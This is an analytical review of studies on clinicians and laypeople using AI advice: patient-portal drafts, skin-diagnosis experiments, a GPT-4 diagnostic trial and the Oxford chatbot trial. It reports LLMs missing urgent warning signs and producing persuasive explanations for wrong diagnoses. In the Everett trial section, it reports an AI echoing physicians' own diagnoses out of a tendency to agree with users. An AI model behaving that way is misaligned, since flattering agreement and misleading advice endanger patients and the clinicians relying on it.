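The 20 physicians in Biro's study worked at 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth suggested that a child had a stomach bug when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

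The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft without correcting the error. Editing a draft therefore doesn't prove that someone has checked its medical content.

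In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They also mention confirmation bias, workload and a tendency to stop considering other diagnoses once the AI has offered a plausible one.

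### The missing comparison

With only 20 physicians, the observed miss rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Four errors are also too few to represent all the mistakes an LLM might make.

A more serious problem is that no physicians wrote replies from scratch, so the study can't show how many of the errors the drafts caused. A physician reading about a vomiting child might think of a stomach bug without an AI draft, and might not know the latest vaccination guidance. Clinicians in the studies that Goddard pooled made many errors without faulty advice. If half of Biro's physicians would have overlooked the blood clot unaided, the draft would account for only 15 percentage points of the 65% miss rate.

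The trust ratings cannot fill this gap because 18 of the 20 physicians trusted the AI, which leaves only two to compare them with. Like the first Lahore trial, the simulation had no advice attributed to a human, so it cannot isolate trust in machines. It is good evidence that a physician's check can fail, but weaker evidence that automation bias is the cause.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) did include answers that doctors wrote from scratch. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer unaided, another edited a GPT-4o draft, and a third told GPT-4o how to revise the draft. The surgeons' colleagues then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

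The unaided answers scored worst for accuracy, completeness and safety. Harmful ratings were rare under every method: 14 for unaided answers, 7 for edited drafts and 5 for drafts revised by instruction. Like the students in Skitka's flight simulator, the surgeons did better overall with an imperfect aid than without one.

The doctors also left in some advice that they would not have given themselves. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One surgeon advises patients to wait two weeks before bathing their heads, but kept a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

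The comparison favoured the drafts in some ways. The questions were common ones, and the researchers had not added errors to the drafts. Unaided answers averaged 90 characters, against 335 for edited drafts, and such short answers easily seem incomplete. The results suggest that drafts can improve routine advice, but provide little evidence about what happens when a draft overlooks an emergency.

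### How drafts change what physicians write

A draft can change a physician's advice even when it contains no obvious error. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) studied this with six radiation oncologists in Boston in *The effect of using a large language model*. They used GPT-4 to create 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks a question, and an oncologist edited them for realism. The six physicians first replied to 26 messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's draft replies to 26 messages.

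The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words. The drafts averaged 169 words, and the edited versions averaged 160. The content of the edited replies differed from what the physicians wrote unaided, but not significantly from the drafts. Compared with the physicians' own replies, the drafts offered more education, more advice on self-care and more plans for what to do if things got worse. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to explain what the clinician would do next.

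Chen, Guevara and colleagues also found that physicians agreed more on clinical content when they edited AI drafts than when they wrote replies unaided. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, rose from 0.10 for unaided replies to 0.52 for edited drafts. More consistent advice may be good for patients, but physicians who start from the same text will tend to agree whether that text is right or wrong.

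In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the physicians judged that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one assessment they judged that a draft could cause death. Most of these drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was, as two of Biro's drafts did. The figures describe drafts before editing, so they do not show how many dangerous statements the physicians would have left in.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues interpret the change in content as a sign of automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a given starting point. Anchoring is the safer explanation, because trust in machines cannot explain why physicians kept the wording of drafts they thought a human had written. The researchers did not tell the physicians who had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases the physicians thought a human had, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study.

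Physicians may also have kept the extra material because they thought it useful and would have written it themselves with more time. Patients might agree, since Duke's respondents preferred the longer AI replies. But if physicians take their assessment of what a patient needs from the draft, it is hard to argue that the software gives no decision support.

### Drafts in live use

Biro and Chen both asked physicians to work from the drafts, but in practice clinicians can ignore them and usually do. The table combines the Stanford and Groningen results with those from UCHealth in Colorado (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*) and NYU Langone Health in New York (TechTarget, *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*).

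| Health system | Period | Share of drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | July–August 2023 | 20% | No significant change |
| UCHealth | September 2023–March 2024 | 12% | Not measured |
| NYU Langone | October 2023–August 2024 | 12%, rising to about 20% | Replies 7% faster with a draft |
| Groningen | March–June 2024 | 58% | No significant change |

"Used" usually means the clinician clicked a button to start from the draft. In Groningen, clinicians did this for 529 of 919 replies, but in 302 of those the final message had less than a 10% word match with the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that some clinicians clicked the button by accident. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of the draft, a rate much closer to that of the American hospitals. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu,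 Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes another pilot in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing.

Reading a draft takes up some of the time clinicians save by not typing. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 physicians in San Diego who received drafts with 70 who did not. Those with drafts spent longer reading messages, spent no less time replying, and wrote longer replies. Even so, Stanford's clinicians reported a lower mental workload, which fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale.

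Clinicians who work with these drafts also seem more sceptical than Biro's volunteers. At UCHealth, only 28% of physicians and advanced practice clinicians agreed that the tool had minimal risk of giving incorrect information, and 12% agreed that it rarely needed significant edits. Among nurses, 67% saw minimal risk. English and colleagues suggest that physicians may receive the more complex messages, which are harder for an LLM to answer.

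### Why clinicians rewrite so much

An analysis from Dartmouth College helps to explain the low uptake. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and clinicians. The university's news article, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes the portal as already using AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the health system had not adopted such drafts for live messages. The researchers generated drafts separately and compared them with clinicians' actual replies. They used most of the exchanges to train models and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

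They estimated how much editing a draft would save from two proportions. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. The score combines them:

2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Suppose two of a draft's ten sentences match the clinician's reply, and they cover half of what the clinician wanted to write. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5 and the score is about 0.29. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as 29% less editing, assuming that adding and deleting text take equal effort.

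The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24, so a clinician would rewrite about three-quarters of a colleague's message too. Heavy editing may therefore reflect differences in style and judgement as much as errors in the draft. These scores are rough estimates because they come from the smallest test set, of 100 partly synthetic messages.

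The drafts consistently asked too few questions. Across the three test sets, 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training. But 82% of those drafts proposed a treatment plan, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

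### How low uptake and missed errors can both be true

The draft about nausea contains nothing obviously false, so a clinician could easily approve it. Clinicians may be good at discarding drafts with visible faults and worse at noticing a missing question or warning in a draft that reads well.

Evidence from Stanford partly supports this. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an LLM to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from live care. The LLM found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they had discarded. Wrong names, incomplete answers and a lack of empathy were less common in the used drafts, but failures to direct the patient to more urgent care, and to say when to seek further help, were slightly more common.

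The overall difference is large, but the evidence on subtle errors is limited. The LLM found only 36 errors in the used drafts, so an increase of about one percentage point in a type of error is only one or two cases. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and assigned exactly the same error labels as the LLM to only half of them. The count also comes from unedited drafts, and clinicians may have corrected some errors before replying.

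A rough calculation shows how dangerous errors could reach patients even if clinicians discard most drafts. Suppose an LLM writes 1,000 drafts and 70 contain a dangerous error, about the rate that Chen, Guevara and colleagues found. If clinicians start their replies from only 200 of the drafts, chosen without regard to errors, 14 of those will be dangerous. If they avoid faulty drafts as well as Stanford's clinicians seem to, the number falls to about six. If they then miss two-thirds of the errors, as Biro's physicians did, about four dangerous messages reach patients.

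The rates come from different studies, and the true number could be higher or lower. Clinicians answering their own patients know the medical history and are responsible for the outcome, so they may catch more errors than Biro's volunteers did. But dangerous omissions may be harder to spot than the average error, in which case choosing which drafts to use would filter out fewer of them.

The uptake figures are also from 2023 and 2024, and better drafts are now available. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written each reply. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from the hospital's own setups of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the GPT-4.1 and Gemini drafts would need less editing.

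Better drafts should contain fewer errors, but clinicians will probably use more of them and, if Biro and colleagues are right about vigilance, read them less carefully. In the calculation above, using 600 drafts instead of 200 would cancel out a fall in the rate of dangerous errors from 7% to 2.3%, even if clinicians checked each draft as closely as before.

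## The skin-diagnosis experiments that tested the public and doctors

Most of Biro's physicians missed serious errors in AI drafts, although medical knowledge should help people catch such mistakes. To compare people with and without medical training, Xu, Hu and colleagues showed photographs of skin to 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). They concluded that laypeople tend to follow an AI whether it is right or wrong, while physicians resist its errors. The evidence is good for laypeople but much weaker for physicians, who did a different task. The physicians got few answers right without the AI, so its errors could not lower their accuracy much.

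### Two tasks, four kinds of advice and two orders

Each layperson looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). Beforehand, they studied the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and practised on two examples. An image-recognition model also classified each photograph. Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant, close to its normal accuracy.

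In a harder task, physicians and students typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema). On average, their model was correct on 9.5 of the 12 photographs.

Every participant received one of four kinds of advice:

- **Prediction alone:** the model's diagnosis and how confident it was.
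- **Heat map:** the prediction, with colours marking the parts of the photograph that had influenced it most.
- **Similar images:** the prediction, with three other photographs that had the same diagnosis.
- **LLM explanation:** the prediction, with a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images.

The image model made the diagnosis, and the LLM was instructed to explain the reasons for it, so when the image model was wrong, the LLM argued for a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the LLM wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the LLM rarely invented features, but often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present.

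Participants also saw the advice in one of two orders. Some answered unaided, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Others saw the advice with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

### Laypeople followed right and wrong advice

Laypeople who answered before seeing the advice were right 69.7% of the time at first and 75.8% of the time after seeing it. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

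| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the department of the study's lead author, Orson Xu, reports that the LLM figures in the published version are about 13% and 21%.

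Unlike the MIT participants, who only rated wrong answers, these laypeople changed right diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice. They relied too much on the AI when making a decision, though the decision did not affect anyone's health. The experiment did not include the same advice from a human, so it cannot show automation bias in the strict sense.

The LLM explanation produced the largest swing between right and wrong advice, at 34.5 points, compared with 23.2 points for the prediction alone. The difference of 11.3 points is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 22 points. Neither the LLM explanation's advantage when the AI was right nor its disadvantage when the AI was wrong was significant separately. Its differences from the heat map and the similar images were not significant either.

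Xu and colleagues suggest that LLM explanations persuade because they turn an ambiguous picture into a complete, easy-to-follow story. A reader told that a border is irregular may then see it as irregular. The experiment may also have made the LLM unusually persuasive, because participants had just learned a checklist of warning signs and the LLM was instructed to base its reasons on the same checklist. People without that lesson might find the explanation less convincing, or might accept it even more readily because they had nothing to check it against.

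Laypeople could not easily tell good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI's diagnosis was right, poorly rated LLM explanations improved diagnostic accuracy more than poorly rated heat maps or sets of images did. Zewe goes further in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reporting that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint's comparison does not establish this, because it compares poorly rated text with other poorly rated formats, not with highly rated text.

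### Whether the laypeople relied too much overall

A layperson who copied every prediction would have scored 83.3%, well above the participants' 75.8%. Participants relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Judged on accuracy alone, they would have done better by trusting this AI more.

Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior researcher on the study, as saying that a wrong prediction hurts performance more than a right one helps. This is true for each photograph, but participants saw five right predictions for every wrong one. The figures can be used to estimate how accurate an AI must be before it helps. If p is the share of predictions that are right, an LLM explanation breaks even when:

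13.4 × p = 21.1 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 61%. The same calculation gives 63% for the prediction alone, so adding an LLM explanation hardly changed the point at which the AI became useful. The explanation mostly increased the gains above that point and the losses below it. In reality, people might notice that a much less accurate AI was unreliable and follow it less often.

The size of the fall also depends on how many right answers people had to lose. With an unaided accuracy of 70%, they could gain at most 30 points and lose as many as 70. With LLM explanations, they made about 44% of the possible gain and about 30% of the possible loss. This suggests that they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, provided that they did reasonably well unaided on the photographs that the AI got wrong. If their unaided accuracy on those photographs was below about 38%, the share they lost would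 be larger than the share they gained, which would suggest the opposite.

Overall accuracy also counts two very different mistakes equally. Calling a mole a melanoma may lead to an unnecessary appointment, while calling a melanoma a mole may delay cancer treatment. Nearly all the improvement with AI came from fewer false alarms. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points for moles but by only 0.5 points for melanomas, which was not a significant change.

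Lutton (2026) describes another randomised study, in *JAMA Dermatology*, in which people tried to name skin conditions from photographs. Those using an AI tool were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those using ordinary methods, and were more confident. But they did not understand the next steps for care any better.

### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

Physicians' accuracy, by contrast, changed by no more than about two points when the AI was wrong, whatever kind of advice they received. Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall", and Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians use an explanation to check a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form one.

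That may be so, but the two groups' starting points make their results hard to compare.

| | Laypeople | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Melanoma or mole | Name the disease |
| Right answers unaided | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Right answers with AI | 75.8% | About 33% |
| Accuracy of the AI | 83.3% | About 79% |

The physicians' scores in the table count only their first choice of diagnosis. Their unaided accuracy was 11.5%, so their score could not fall by more than 11.5 points unless they did better than average on the photographs that the AI got wrong. The laypeople's score fell by 21 points, nearly twice that limit.

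The number of relevant answers was also small. If about half of the 153 physicians answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, only about 20 of their initial answers would have been right and then contradicted by the AI. The physicians may well have kept those answers, but 20 answers are weak evidence that expertise protects people in general.

The physicians' task also hid most of any over-reliance. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, and a physician first writes "ringworm" and then switches to the AI's wrong suggestion of eczema. The physician has followed bad advice, but the accuracy score doesn't change because both answers are wrong. This can't happen to laypeople choosing between two options, because anyone who starts with the wrong answer already agrees with the AI's wrong prediction. A better test for physicians would count how often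 they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever they had written first.

The physicians' low accuracy does not mean they were incompetent, because they had only a photograph, without the patient's history or a physical examination, and Xu and colleagues chose conditions that doctors often find difficult to diagnose on dark skin. In the experiment that Lutton describes, laypeople without AI also named few conditions correctly. If Xu's laypeople had done a similar open-ended task, their accuracy could hardly have fallen either, and they might have seemed as resistant to AI errors as the physicians.

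Physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first choice was right only 33% of the time after they saw its prediction. More than half of the right predictions did not become a physician's first choice. Physicians ranked some of these second or third, since the share of cases with the right diagnosis in their top three rose from 16% to about 60%. Physicians who rank so much advice below their first choice will avoid some of the AI's errors without recognising them.

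Physicians gained least from LLM explanations, which raised the accuracy of their first choice by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. Zewe reports this as evidence that clinicians perform best without an explanation, but the difference was not significant. The explanations may also have helped physicians judge when they were likely to be right. Their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy when they worked unaided (a correlation of 0.08), but the correlation rose to 0.49 with LLM explanations. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or refer the patient to a specialist.

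Doctors did much worse with wrong advice in Dratsch's mammography experiment and the first Lahore trial, where their starting accuracy was higher and could fall further. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result conflicts with some earlier studies of doctors outside dermatology. The low starting accuracy of the physicians in Xu's study could explain much of that conflict.

### How the study defined deference

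Xu and colleagues also measured resistance to the AI by counting "deferential" participants, who gave no right answers on the cases that the AI got wrong. But a participant could meet this definition without following the AI, just by not knowing the answers.

Someone who ignores the AI and is right with probability a will get two such cases wrong with probability (1 − a)². That probability is 78% (0.885²) for a physician with the average unaided accuracy of 11.5%, and 9% (0.303²) for a layperson with 69.7% accuracy. Most physicians would therefore count as deferential even if they had never looked at the AI's advice.

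The measure works better for laypeople. Those classed as deferential scored 65.8% unaided, and the others scored 72.5%. Given the overall average of 69.7%, about four in ten laypeople must have been classed as deferential, far more than the 9% expected if they had ignored the AI. The photographs the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too, but even if unaided accuracy on them was 50%, only 25% of laypeople would fail both. Many laypeople therefore do seem to have accepted the AI's wrong answers.

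Xu and colleagues also report that deferential participants were less accurate without the AI, and conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That is plausible, but the definition of deferential would produce this pattern even if participants ignored the AI, because less accurate people are more likely to meet it. A person who is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting two cases wrong unaided, while a person who is right 80% of the time has a 4% chance.

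Comparing physicians with medical students is a fairer test of expertise because both groups did the same task. After adjusting for other characteristics, Xu and colleagues found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who reported knowing more about skin disease.

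A difference in knowledge alone could produce a gap of this size. If students were right 8% of the time unaided, 85% of them would fail two cases without any influence from the AI, compared with 78% of physicians. The analysis adjusted for reported knowledge and years of experience, but not for unaided accuracy. The students' result could therefore mean that physicians are better at rejecting bad advice, or just that they know a few more answers.

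The preprint's figures don't show resilience rising steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI reports that it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with participants who had 1 to 3 years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were significantly less likely to be deferential, but those with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 years were not. The most experienced group was probably small, so its result is uncertain.

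Testing physicians on the laypeople's task would give a clearer answer. Physicians should do well at telling melanomas from moles, so they would usually start with the right answer, and any switch to the AI's wrong answer would show up as an error.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

People may anchor more on a suggestion if they see it before forming their own opinion. Xu and colleagues found that more physicians deferred to the AI when they saw its advice first. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among those who received LLM explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance.

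The evidence for the increase is weak. Dividing 153 physicians among four kinds of advice and two orders leaves about 19 in each group, so a 19-point increase amounts to about four people. After adjustment for other characteristics, the increase was 12.1 points and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval -4.4 to 28.6). Among laypeople, seeing the AI first raised the deferential share by an average of 8.4 points, which was also not significant after adjustment.

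LLM explanations also do not appear to have caused more deference than other advice when physicians saw the AI first. The adjusted shares of deferential physicians were 1 to 7 percentage points higher for the other three kinds of advice. The increase from answering first to seeing the AI first was largest with LLM explanations, mainly because few physicians who received them were deferential when they answered first.

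Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's suggestion made almost no difference to their final accuracy. Laypeople who answered first finished 0.5 points higher than those who saw the AI first, and physicians who answered first finished 2.0 points lower, but neither difference was significant. If seeing the AI first does make people defer to it more, they may lose accuracy when it is wrong and gain about as much when it is right.

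In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues varied when 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, received advice from an AI. The physicians worked through up to six vignettes based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 specially instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case for a second opinion. The system also summarized where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticized each diagnosis.

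| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 3.0 points higher overall than those who saw it second, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This result goes against Xu and colleagues' recommendation that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

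The two studies are compatible, because Everett and colleagues did not add errors to the AI's advice. Physicians who score 75% would usually do better by staying close to the suggestions of an AI that scores 87% on its own. Xu and colleagues focused on cases where the AI is wrong. A hospital choosing between the two orders would need to know how often its AI makes mistakes and how serious they are.

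Advice could still do harm in Everett's trial. When physicians received a second opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). Goddard's review found a similar rate of negative consultations in older studies, although a lower score does not always mean that a right diagnosis became a wrong one.

Having the physician answer first had an unexpected disadvantage in this trial, because the AI often used the physician's answers when it was supposed to ignore them and form its own opinion. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half with the physician answering first and half with the AI answering first. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of the physician-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. They connect this to the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users.

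A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use, and may make a physician more confident in a mistake. Xu's image model couldn't repeat the participants' answers because it never received them. Someone who wants the benefit of thinking first could use a chatbot the same way, by writing down a diagnosis without sharing it.

The physicians in Everett's trial gained more from AI than those in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same vignettes. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the system's instructions and structured workflow. Their participants were also more familiar with generative AI. In their trial, 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

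### Telling users about a model's limitations

Warning people about an AI's weaknesses might help them decide when to trust it, even if the order of advice has little effect on overall accuracy. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK. Each participant viewed 15 photographs of skin marks, each with an AI's estimate of how likely the mark was to be a melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a heat map. They rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was.

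Beforehand, participants received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples where the AI was confident
- two examples where the AI was unconfident
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction

The last introduction disclosed a serious limitation, because the skin mark had not changed. Trust in individual predictions differed significantly between participants who saw this introduction and those who saw no examples. In some analyses, the two groups also differed significantly in how closely that trust matched the AI's performance. But Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent. The introductions did not significantly change general trust in the system after the analysis accounted for people's existing attitudes.

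The comparison between the first and last groups also mixes two changes, because the last group saw both the examples and the demonstration. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of disclosing the limitation, since both saw one confident and one unconfident example. Trust did not differ significantly between those two groups.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the photographs people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of photographs, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than others. The sets explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the AI's actual performance, while the introductions explained about 3%.

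Part of that gap comes from how the researchers measured it. If everyone rated their trust at 70 out of 100 regardless of what they saw, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would seem perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained 50% would seem to trust the AI too much. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed any difference in the AI's accuracy. When Ventura and colleagues analysed the trust ratings themselves, the sets explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions another 5.4%.

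People did not become better at judging the AI over the 15 photographs, which is unsurprising because they never learned whether a prediction was right. Their ratings of how much they trusted a prediction and how accurate they thought it was had correlations of about 0.9. A trust rating here therefore seems to be mostly a guess about accuracy, unlike the Duke ratings of satisfaction with a doctor's message.

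The participants judged predictions but made no diagnoses of their own, so a change in their trust might not have changed what they did. Xu and colleagues recommend showing users how uncertain an AI is about each case. A general warning that blurring can alter a prediction is less specific, like the overall accuracy figure in the second Lahore trial, but it could still be useful if people acted on it. Someone using such a tool at home could photograph the same mole several times in different light and doubt the result if the AI's answer changed.

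## The Oxford trial of members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

People who consult a chatbot at home must describe their symptoms and ask questions, which nobody had to do in the skin experiments because the AI examined the photograph itself. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and had most of them discuss the scenarios with an LLM. The LLMs alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally rely on.

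### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The three doctors had agreed on the right choice beforehand. Participants also named all the conditions they thought relevant to their choice. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from a list drawn up by four other doctors, and wrong guesses were not penalized.

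Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group that could use any source they would normally turn to at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

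| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using an LLM | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Up to about 48% | About 43% |

The 48% is calculated from the published odds ratio. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), so if the LLM users were right at most 34.5% of the time, the control group was right at most 48% of the time. The 43% is the average across all four groups, which did not differ significantly in their choice of action. All four tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

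The LLMs were mediocre at choosing a course of action even when given the whole scenario, and Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people using it. Someone who always followed the models' advice would still take the wrong course of action about half the time. But the models almost always identified what might be wrong with the patient, while most of their users did not.

The control group may have done better at naming conditions because a health website usually lists a condition's symptoms together, so a reader can compare the list with the scenario. A chatbot, by contrast, may respond only to the symptoms the user thought to mention. The trial did not test this explanation.

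### Where the right answers were lost

The conversation logs show how far the right answer got. Averaged over the three models, the figures for every 100 cases are roughly:

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 95 |
| The model talks to a user | 69 |
| The user gives a final answer | 34 or fewer |

More right answers were lost after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition (at least 34) than before it had done so (about 26).

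Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and nine did not. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a chatbot suggesting indigestion to a participant with the gallstones scenario who had left out where the pain was and how often it came.

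The models also made mistakes. In two cases, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, they focused on a minor phrase in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one case, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency line in the same conversation.

A user's omission can be hard to separate from a model's mistake. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but they also note that only the person who received the right advice had said the headache came on suddenly. That detail matters a great deal in diagnosing a haemorrhage. Even so, the symptoms both people reported should have been enough for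 a warning, because they also suggest meningitis.

Some of the early loss may come from what people asked. When the researchers tested the models alone, they told them to list the relevant conditions, but several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. Thirty conversations are too few to say how common each of these failures was.

In its news release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the University of Oxford attributes the risk to the chatbots' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. That explains only part of the risk, because users also did not adopt many of the chatbots' correct suggestions.

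### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the same conversations

Participants could rely too much or too little on the chatbot only after it gave advice, by accepting wrong suggestions or ignoring right ones. Leaving out a symptom before then is therefore neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

Under-reliance was very common. Copying down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have earned participants credit in about 69% of cases, at least twice as often as they received it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since the scoring rewarded long lists and nobody had told them to copy. Some may also have considered a condition without writing it down.

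Some participants probably also relied on the chatbots too much. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Many of the wrong conditions in those answers presumably came from the chatbots, though the published figures do not separate them from participants' own ideas.

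If participants had chosen conditions at random from the chatbot's suggestions, 34.0% of their choices would have been right, so they did only slightly better than chance. They discarded many of the suggestions, but the ones they kept were hardly more reliable than the rest. In this they resemble the imaginary reader who rejects a fifth of an AI's answers regardless of content.

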